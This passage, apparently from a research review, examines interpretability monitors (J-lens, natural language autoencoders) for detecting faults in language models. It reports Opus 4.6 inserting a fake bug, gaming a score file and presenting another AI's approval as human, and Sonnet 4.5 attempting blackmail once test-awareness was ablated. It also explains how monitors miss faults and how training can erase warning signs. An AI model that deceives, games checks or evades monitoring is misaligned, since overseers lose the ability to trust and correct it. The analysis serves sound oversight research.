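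Shortcuts can work less well on unfamiliar inputs, which could help auditors. Tsilivis and colleagues found that their models usually did worse on unfamiliar kinds of input after they had stopped writing their steps, and compare this to a practised driver who makes mistakes when conditions change. A harmful habit might similarly fail in unusual situations. Alternatively, the model might have to work out what to do there, which could bring the relevant concepts back into the readout, though nobody has shown that this happens.

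Some evidence from AI agents suggests that written notes influence an agent less the more often their content recurs in training. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) studied agents that operate graphical interfaces with the help of such notes. Before the agents were trained on the notes' content, reading a note changed their action in 42% of the steps tested. After training, it did so in 15% to 22%, depending on the type of note. Among notes about where to find things on a screen, the third that recurred least in training kept 73% of their earlier effect, while the third that recurred most kept only 11%. This resembles the habit argument, in which repetition makes readable concepts redundant. But the notes are text that the agent reads, so the result is not direct evidence about the J-space.

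### The missing experiment

To test the habit argument, researchers would have to reinforce one behaviour for increasing lengths of time and check at each stage whether the J-lens shows it and whether the behaviour depends on what the lens shows. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The reward-hacking organism has too few checkpoints and no test of dependence. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of each fault constant across training methods, and suggest training organisms at several strengths next. That would come close to the experiment needed, but strength is an imperfect measure of how long a behaviour has been reinforced, because reinforcement can continue after the behaviour's frequency has stopped rising.

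A suitable behaviour would be cheating on visible tests, learned by trial and error rather than from documents describing it. Researchers could save the model after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rewarded attempts, and keep training it well after it nearly always cheats. As controls, they could reinforce a harmless behaviour in one copy for just as long, and train another copy on the same tasks without rewarding cheating.

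At each checkpoint, they would measure visibility as the share of attempts in which relevant words appear in the readout before the model cheats. People who don't know the fault should choose the words, or at least choose them before seeing the results. The researchers would then remove those words' directions and, in a separate run, the same number of unrelated J-lens directions. If the model cheats at rate r₀ with the unrelated directions removed and r₁ with the relevant ones removed, its dependence on the readable words is

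D = (r₀ − r₁) / r₀.

Suppose r₀ is 80% and r₁ is 20% after 1,000 attempts, so D is 0.75. If r₀ is 95% and r₁ is 93% after 100,000 attempts, D has fallen to about 0.02, and the model no longer needs those words to cheat. Measuring the model's choice between an honest and a cheating line of code at a single token, without letting it write freely, would avoid most of the problem Nanda raises.

| Visibility | Dependence | Likely explanation |
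|---|---|---|
| High | High | The lens shows concepts that the model uses to cheat |
| High | Low | The words are a trace of training, and the cheating runs without them |
| Low | High | The words matter even at low ranks, or appear at positions the monitor doesn't check |
| Low | Low | The cheating is a habit that the lens misses, or it depends on words nobody chose |

If the habit argument is right, a trained behavior such as cheating depends less on the words in the readout as the model practices it. The words might fade later or not at all, which would reconcile the argument with the results from the model organisms. A monitor would still raise an alarm while the words remained, but further training could remove them without removing the cheating, because the cheating would no longer depend on them.

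To distinguish a habit from a poor choice of words, researchers could also repeat the broader ablation of the strongest J-space directions. They would need to refit the lens at later checkpoints, since training might change the directions it reads. An independent label for what the model represents would also help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an organism with a marker that labels whether it believes it is in a test, so researchers can score the J-lens against a known answer. A similar marker for cheating might itself keep the concept readable, so researchers would have to train some copies of the model without it.

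Outside researchers already have some of the materials. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a version of the organism that satisfies reward-model biases, along with its training data. Researchers could continue its training and remove "reward" and "bias" at each stage to see whether the model still adds chocolate to recipes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the J-lens to the changes fine-tuning makes, to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that a specific trigger sets off. A backdoor would be a good second behaviour to test, because a fixed response to a fixed trigger is the kind of computation most likely to become a habit.

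## Decoders that describe activations in sentences

A J-lens readout can show "reward" and "bias" without showing how the two are related. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in prose, so they can express phrases and relations that a list of words leaves out. However, much of the detail in their descriptions is wrong.

### From an activation to text and back

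*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models both adapted from the model under study. The describing model receives a prompt that asks it to explain a vector, and the activation replaces the input vector of one token in that prompt. The describing model then writes four or five short passages. The rebuilding model reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

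A plain copy of the original model writes nonsense when it receives an activation this way, so the researchers first train it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads the beginning of a document and writes down what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. The describing model is trained to produce this summary from the activation, and the rebuilding model is trained to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the pair typically explains 30–40% of the variance.

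In the next stage, which uses no summaries, the describing model writes several descriptions of each activation h. The rebuilding model turns each one into an estimate ĥ, and the reward is −‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring kinds of description more likely, while the rebuilding model learns to reconstruct activations from them. A penalty keeps the descriptions close in style to those from the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

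Suppose a model has just added chocolate to a banana bread recipe. The researchers scale every activation to length one, so the squared error is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the activation h and its estimate ĥ. If guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5, and the description "a recipe" leads to an estimate with c = 0.85, the error is 0.3 and the description explains 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 40% of the variance. If "a recipe with chocolate added to please a reward model" leads to c = 0.925, the error falls to 0.15 and the description explains 70%. The longer description gets a higher reward because its estimate is closer to h, and the reward doesn't measure whether the description is true.

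The rebuilding model is a network that can fill in whatever usually goes with a recipe, so the 60–80% is not the share of the activation that the text describes. It also isn't comparable with the J-lens's 10%, because the J-lens reconstruction only adds up fixed vectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good score shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. A description could identify the activation and still be wrong about what it does.

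NLAs have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the NLA descriptions portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

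The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. This is good evidence that the edited text corresponds to something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't show whether that is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers.

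### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they can put an instruction in a model's system prompt, record activations from the conversation that follows, and ask the oracle what the instruction was. It has no rebuilding model to satisfy. (The oracle lens, despite its name, is a different kind of tool.)

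Questions make it easier to look for something specific, but they also give the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, a fluent oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that scores shifted by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question. One oracle, reading activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

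### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

Suppose the describing model writes "user" wherever it should write "developer", and the other way round, and the rebuilding model switches the words back. If D is the describing model, R the rebuilding model and σ the switch, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ D) = R ∘ D.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that consistently relabelling the descriptions leaves the reconstruction exactly as good. But the relabelled descriptions can lead a reader to blame the wrong party for a deception, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

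To test for private codes, researchers change the wording of a description and check whether the rebuilding model can still use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. The warm start seems to matter, because in some early runs without it the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

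Denamganaï also swapped the rebuilding models of two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's rebuilding model did at least as well with the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own did. With the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own rebuilding model did better than Qwen's on some tests, which suggests that the Gemma NLA has developed some private conventions.

Invented detail, or confabulation, is a bigger problem. An activation may indicate that a passage is about a person's real name without clearly specifying the name, but the describing model still produces fluent, specific text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The passage gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".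 Two of these surnames resemble the right one, so they may well have helped the rebuilding model even though they are false.

The warm start also affects how plausible the claims are. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave an NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. This NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

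### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model read only a description and chose which of ten passages came next in the original text. A second judge split the description into separate claims and compared them with the text before that passage. The figures are percentages.

| Original model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description these claims take up |
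|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The descriptions carry plenty of information, since they identify the right continuation almost every time. But at least three quarters of their claims have no support in the text. Some of these claims may still be right about the activation, because a correct description of a plan that the text doesn't mention also counts as unsupported. A false name or an invented quotation is an error, though, and the describing model that makes these errors also writes the claims about plans, which nobody can check against the text.

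In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on Opus 4.6, broad claims were more often right than specific ones, so it helps to read the NLA's output for themes. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the subject but cited a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

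Although true claims help more, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training in Anthropic's NLAs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose along with the variance explained. Researchers have had some success with other training signals. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a judge could verify, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. They had to restrict the reward to a short final phase, because using it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

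A more demanding test is whether a description helps a reader reject an account that is nearly true. Denamganaï gave a judge model the NLA's description, a true account of a conversation, and up to eight versions of that account with one or two claims changed. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means the judge always preferred the true account. The judge scored 12% with the Qwen NLA and about 25% with the Gemma NLA, compared with 92% to 100% when it was given the conversation itself.

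The same study found that Qwen's descriptions were much better for telling which of several conversations an activation came from. So they convey the topic well but the details poorly, which limits how much they help with the problem of relations. "The user is deceiving the developer" and "the developer is deceiving the user" have the same topic, and someone relying on the description could easily mistake one for the other.

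Training does add some specific information. Lek and colleagues compared each text's description with the description of a closely related text for which some question had a different answer. After a few hundred training steps, the matching description made the right answer roughly 3 to 11 times as likely as the other description did, up from about 2 to 3 times. But the questions covered things like topic, tense and whether a name appeared, and none directly tested who did what to whom.

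### Three readouts in the same audit

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, an SAE and an NLA by giving each to the same automated investigator, an AI agent built on Opus 4.6. The investigator had to assess eighteen claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, and could request a readout at any position. A judge model gave each answer up to ten points, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. The J-lens readout listed the top 25 words at the single layer that the NLA read.

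| What the model did in the transcript | Claims | J-lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to blackmail an executive, without mentioning a test | 1 | Similar |
| Planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" | 4 | Similar |
| Reported 491 after a rigged calculator returned 492 | 4 | Similar |
| Kept working out 24 but answered 48 | 3 | Similar |
| Answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
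| Gave an even number for a reward when asked for an odd one | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The J-lens investigator did slightly better than the NLA investigator on the first four transcripts. It also did modestly better than the SAE investigator on four claims and worse on one. This is a good result for a tool that costs much less to build and run than an NLA.

In the reward-hacking transcript, one claim was that the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being evaluated. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". The readout did not show how these words were connected. "Reward" could have appeared because the model was acting to get the reward, or only because it had read the word in its instructions. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda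 suggests the same explanation, that reward hacking may be hard to express in single tokens.

The language-switching failure is different because "Russian" is an ordinary word. The claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before reaching "vodka", the first culturally Russian cue in the message. The investigator rejected it because the J-lens showed no Russian-specific words at those early positions. The J-lens may have missed the information, possibly because that information was outside the J-space or easier to read at another layer.

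The other possibility is that the NLA was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the describing model could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Because it is an adapted version of Claude, it might have made the same guess about the user from the same subtle cues. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so its answer didn't depend on that word. But this doesn't show where in the message Claude made the inference.

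The comparison can't settle which tool is more accurate, because the answer key came from the NLA study. If the NLA made a mistake that the researchers accepted, an investigator using the J-lens would be marked wrong for a correct answer. The key has some independent support. For the rigged calculator, for instance, a separate method of tracing computations also indicated that the model had used an answer it worked out earlier. Nanda finds the key plausible but doesn't trust NLAs enough to be confident in it. The comparison is stronger evidence that the J-lens can recover many of the NLA's findings than that the NLA is more accurate.

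### Agreement about being in a test

The two tools also partly agree about evaluation awareness, a model's representation of its situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues took about 94,000 positions from audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, each at the start of one of the model's turns. An NLA-based procedure had flagged 198 of them because the NLA's description presented the situation as a test but the model's output did not. The researchers compared these 198 with 594 of the other positions, using a simple J-lens score based on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared relative to 100 unrelated words.

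The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Chance would give 0.5. This is substantial agreement for a score based on only two words, but the score wouldn't be a good alarm by itself. For example, if a threshold caught 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the others, it would raise about 158 alarms that matched the NLA and more than 23,000 that didn't across all 94,000 positions.

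As expected, both measures also rose when researchers pushed activations towards "this is a test", fell when they pushed the other way, and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking text would respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being in a test. Both tools could therefore be wrong in the same way. Nanda expects their results to be correlated anyway, because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, and counts their agreement as only some support for each.

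### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a tool without relying on another one by putting the information into the model themselves. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. It reports that the NLA gave a different answer for each of three versions of the same model, even though all three received identical text, so the NLA can't have been merely rewriting the input.

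This also shows that an NLA can reveal something added to the model after the NLA was trained. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that NLAs explained almost as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original model as on the original itself. An auditor may therefore be able to use an existing NLA on a new version of a model.

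*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* tests the J-space boundary most directly. It appears to be the full account of the Llama experiment that Viswanath described in a forum comment. The experiment used vectors for 24 concepts, such as "elephants" and "secrecy", and split each into a part inside the main J-lens directions and a part outside them. Each part was added to Llama-3.3-70B's activations separately, at equal strength. The model named the concept 80% of the time when it received the inside part and never when it received the outside part. The NLA's descriptions named it every time in both cases.

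In another version, the tester combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another, such as "justice" with "loneliness". The model named a concept in only 3 of 12 trials, always the inside one, while the NLA named both in all 12. When no concept was planted, the NLA produced no false alarms.

The boundary is questionable, though. The tester first set it at 200 directions and got the opposite result with 16 concepts. The model named the outside part about half the time and never named the inside part. The tester then tried a range of boundaries and chose 2,000 directions, where the separation was cleanest. That region is also much larger than the J-space of Gurnee and colleagues, which allows at most about 25 words at a time.

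The outside part also made the concept's word at least several hundred thousand times as likely on neutral text. The J-lens is designed to detect this kind of effect, so it might have detected this part too. The tester compared the NLA with the model's own reports, not with a J-lens readout, so the experiment is good evidence that NLAs can read things a model doesn't report, but weaker evidence that they can read things the J-lens can't. In a preliminary test on line lengths, the J-lens showed the exact character count, while the NLA gave only vague and partly invented descriptions.

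Bazzani and Mossing tested naturally occurring information by asking Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a blog author's age group and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. So the descriptions can reveal information that a model represents but doesn't report well. But Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen did with either input, so an operator with access to such a model might not need the NLA for this.

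### Which gaps remain

NLAs largely remove the limit of a one-token vocabulary, and they probably reach some activity outside the J-space. They can also describe relations, but not reliably enough to establish who did what. It is less clear whether they can explain why a model did something, which auditors often want to know.

Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe detected the hint's influence in the activation just before the answer, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and questions. None of the 1,095 NLA descriptions at that position mentioned a hint, and readers did little better with the descriptions than without them. An activation oracle didn't help either, although it received only a general request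 to describe the text, not a question about the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing found that results on their own hint test stopped improving early in NLA training. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The successful probe suggests that, at least in some models, the activations contain this information but the description omits it. Longer training might not fix this. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became worse at mentioning how a model had solved a maths problem even as the reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because that detail barely helped rebuild the activation.

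The same could be true of a trained habit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to state the trigger, even when other tools can detect it, and they don't know whether an NLA would reveal the trigger. An NLA can at least describe a hidden objective that the model still represents. Investigators using one on the organism that satisfies reward-model biases could identify the cause without access to its training data, which they couldn't do reliably with SAEs. But that NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the underlying idea of reward-model bias.

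Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads activations from 28 layers at once, and it was better at finding concepts planted early in the network. Reading more positions is harder because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging helped detect results that a model had made up, because signs of the fabrication were present throughout the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find, because they were readable mostly at the single token where the model's turn began.

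## What a clean reading can certify

Readouts have often shown something that was missing from a model's text. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The readout included "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. Just before the model's turn, the readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, though someone who saw only these words might have expected it to. The words "fake" and "fictional", which the readout had included early in the prompt, may explain why it didn't.

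### Removing the signs of a test

To check whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", at every position in the layers where the lens works. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| What the model did | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
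| Stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the edited runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But the edit also exposed a tendency that hadn't shown up in the behavioural test, where the model had scored perfectly.

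In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda objects that part of the effect may come from blocking words such as "test", which changes what the model writes next. However, about 52 of the unedited runs also didn't mention a test, and none of them led to blackmail, while about 7% of the edited runs that didn't mention a test did. At that rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs is about 2%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent when they share six prompts, but it suggests that the edit did more than suppress a word.

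Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release provided four cases in which the model really did something wrong.

| What Opus 4.6 did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, "fake" as it wrote "add" |
| Edited the file that held a system's score instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
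| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Had another AI agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a human had given it | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. This is good evidence that the lens can show deceptive intent while a model acts on it. But the researchers already knew what the model had done in each transcript, so the cases don't establish how often the lens would detect deception. Nanda regards them as circumstantial evidence for monitoring.

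A case from Opus 4.5 impressed Nanda more. An automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. At a position inside the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation from the transcript alone.

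### Why researchers can check an alarm but not silence

An alarm gives researchers a specific concept to investigate. They can remove the concept's direction and see whether the behaviour changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "fake". They can also swap the concept for another, read the surrounding text or apply a second tool.

When a reading is clean, researchers have no suspicious concept to remove. They could remove everything the lens can read and check whether a harmful behaviour continues, but they would need to have seen the behaviour first. If only a rare trigger sets off the fault, a model tested without that trigger will behave well both before and after the removal.

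People using a monitor could also test it by planting a concept. If they add the J-lens vector for "sabotage" to an activation and the word doesn't appear in the readout, something is wrong with the monitor. But the monitor will almost certainly pass, because they planted the concept in the form the lens reads. It could still miss a real plan to sabotage something, which the model might represent in another form.

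### How much a clean reading lowers the risk

The effect of a clean reading depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance, before the reading, that the model has the fault.
- c is the coverage, meaning the share of possible faults that pass through the part of the activations the tool can read.
- s is the detection rate for the faults that do pass through it.
- f is the false-alarm rate for models without the fault.

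Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5%, c is 60%, s is 95% and f is 2%. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have the fault. In 300 of these, the fault passes through the readable part, and the monitor catches 285 and misses 15. In the other 200, the monitor has nothing to detect. Of the 9,500 models without the fault, 190 cause false alarms and 9,310 don't. That makes 9,525 clean readings, 215 of them from faulty models, so a model with a clean reading has a 2.3% chance of having the fault.

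In general, a faulty model gives a clean reading either because the fault lies outside the readable part, with probability 1 − c, or because the monitor misses it inside, with probability c(1 − s). These add up to 1 − cs, so by Bayes' theorem the chance of a fault after a clean reading is

p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The formula assumes that a model with a fault outside the readable part never sets off an alarm by chance. If these models had false alarms as often as the others, 4 of the 200 would be caught and the result would fall from 2.26% to 2.22%.

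A perfect detector would catch only the 15 models that the monitor missed, which would lower the risk from 2.3% to 2.1%. With complete coverage and the same detector, the risk would instead fall to 0.27%.

| Coverage c | Detection rate s = 70% | s = 95% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 0.27% | 0% |

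A better detector therefore helps a great deal when coverage is nearly complete but very little when it is low. Even with a perfect detector, a clean reading reduces the odds of a fault by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − c), where c is coverage. That limit is 2.5 at 60% coverage and 10 at 90%. Reducing the odds a hundredfold requires about 99% coverage.

The reliability of an alarm depends much less on coverage. In the example, 285 of the 475 alarms are correct, so the chance of a fault is 60% after an alarm, up from 5% before it. With only 30% coverage, it would still be 43% after an alarm, and the operator could investigate further.

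Repeating the reading can also give false confidence. In the example, one clean reading multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.44. An operator who assumed that each of ten clean readings did the same would put the risk at 0.0014%. But if a fault lies outside the readable part, all ten readings will miss it. Repetition can catch a fault that one reading missed by chance, but it doesn't make more of the model readable, so the risk stays at about 2%. Repetition helps more if the fault passes through the readable part only some of the time, because the operator then has several chances to catch it.

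### Why nobody knows the coverage

Variance explained is not a reliable estimate of c, because the two measure different things. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did. Yet the readable part controlled most of the model's answers to two-hop questions, so coverage of that task was high. The lens covered almost none of the line-wrapping task, because the model wrapped lines using a count that the lens didn't show at all. Anyone using the lens to monitor for a harmful behaviour would need to know which of these tasks the behaviour resembles.

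Tests on model organisms come closer, but they mainly estimate s. Suppose a monitor detects the fault in 95 of 100 organisms. This measures the product cs for those organisms. Researchers chose and implanted the faults, often in ways that leave an unusually clear trace, so nearly all of them may pass through the readable part. In that case c is close to 1, and the 95% estimates s. Faults that develop during ordinary training could have a much lower c, and c could fall if further practice turns them into habits.

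A detector's failure on an organism is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie outside the readable part, or it may lie inside and the detector missed it. Researchers know what the organism does, so they can sometimes distinguish the two cases by removing readable content and testing whether the behavior stops.

To estimate the product for natural faults, researchers would need a set of such faults found without the readout, for instance through user complaints or a review of transcripts. They could then check what the readout had shown. The four cases from Opus 4.6 are a start, but Gurnee and colleagues present them as illustrations, not as a random sample.

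The set would have to be fairly large. If a monitor detected all of 20 such faults, the true rate could still be as low as 86%, because a monitor with that rate would detect all 20 about 5% of the time. With the earlier values of p and f, a detection rate of 86% leaves a risk of 0.7% after a clean reading. Even this figure is optimistic, because faults that people discover by other means are probably easier to detect than the undiscovered ones a monitor is supposed to help find.

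An operator who doesn't know c can still use the formula, but the estimate they enter has to be an average over the possible values. Someone who thinks coverage is equally likely to be 100% or 20% should enter 60%, which again gives 2.3%, far above the 0.27% for complete coverage.

### Layers, positions and transcripts that nobody reads

In practice, monitors read only some layers and positions, so they can miss a fault that is readable in principle. The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. NLAs take so much compute that an operator would have to choose which tokens of a long transcript to read.

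Suppose the relevant concept is readable at only three tokens in a transcript, and the monitor reads a random tenth of all the tokens. The chance that it reads at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so s can't be higher than 27%, however good the readout is at those tokens. With 60% coverage, a clean reading would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.3%. Targeted sampling can do better, as in the audits that read the start of each of the model's turns, but it requires knowing where the concept is likely to be readable.

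Gaps like this have already caused problems in ordinary text monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed internet access had been possible, and reported three incidents. While later assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation group, it found a fourth incident and a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A better detector would not have caught the fourth incident in the original search, because the incident wasn't in the transcripts searched.

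Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like.

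A gap can also last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

If developers use a readout as a training target, clean readings stop being informative, because training may remove the warning signs without removing the fault.

### What researchers claim for the J-lens

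Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools, and think it takes little enough compute to flag transcripts for review on a large scale. But they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that any sophisticated plan must appear there, because a practised behaviour might run without the J-space and the central concept of a plan might have no single-token name. Both are reasons to think that c in the formula is below 1, though Gurnee and colleagues don't estimate how far below.

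Nanda expects the J-lens to suggest hypotheses an auditor might not have thought of, though it may not help at all in a particular investigation. Nanda does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and adds that almost no existing interpretability technique does.

Nanda would use the lens mainly to investigate whether a model that did something strange, perhaps in an audit or in real use, had a bad reason or a harmless one. Nanda calls this model forensics. Unknown coverage does much less damage here than in monitoring, where an empty reading may lead an operator to release the model. Investigators already know that something happened and where in the transcript, and they can test any explanation they draw from the lens. If the lens shows nothing, they have lost only a little time.

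Nanda would also treat a positive reading with some caution. If the J-lens showed signs that a model had silently recognised a test, Nanda would become moderately more confident that it had.

In their part of Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call this kind of mind reading crucial for making models behave ethically. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, but the two positions are compatible because a tool can be crucial and still not be enough on its own.

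### How developers word the evidence

AI companies now publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, and separate risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. In its 2026 documents, Anthropic uses interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence, and its conclusions are mostly statements of probability.

In its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited "exploratory" interpretability investigations to support its claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. It also cited tests of whether the model could sabotage work, whether its written reasoning was faithful, and whether it noticed that it was being tested. In another section, Anthropic argued that there was little risk that training had made the assessment misleading. So if the readouts missed some faults, the argument would be weaker but would not fail.

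METR (2026) reviewed that report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour during them is less informative. The blackmail experiment exposed this problem in Sonnet 4.5. Readouts may help with it, because they can sometimes detect that a model recognises a test when the model doesn't mention it.

Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural tests, the model had silently considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged this low enough, together with other evidence, to keep its confidence in the results. But 29% is the share that its tools detected. If they caught only four out of five cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 36%. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic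 also suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test to study the effect on behaviour, a check that is possible only after a positive finding.

For some of this work, Anthropic used a model that describes activations in prose. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card's methods, says that such a tool may confabulate, but that the analysis treats a concept as solid evidence if the descriptions mention it consistently across positions. This rule is sensible if errors at different positions are independent. A tool that wrongly reported a concept at 10% of positions would then do so at all five of a given set only once in 100,000 times. But if one misleading cue in the text caused the same error throughout a passage, five mentions would be hardly better evidence than one.

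Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The word "new" makes this a comparison. Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall, as posing very low alignment risk. The conclusion therefore relies on that earlier assessment as well as on clean results from the new tests. If both models had the same undetected fault, the comparison would not reveal it.

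The most detailed argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which claims that severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is very unlikely. The report gives four kinds of evidence for this.

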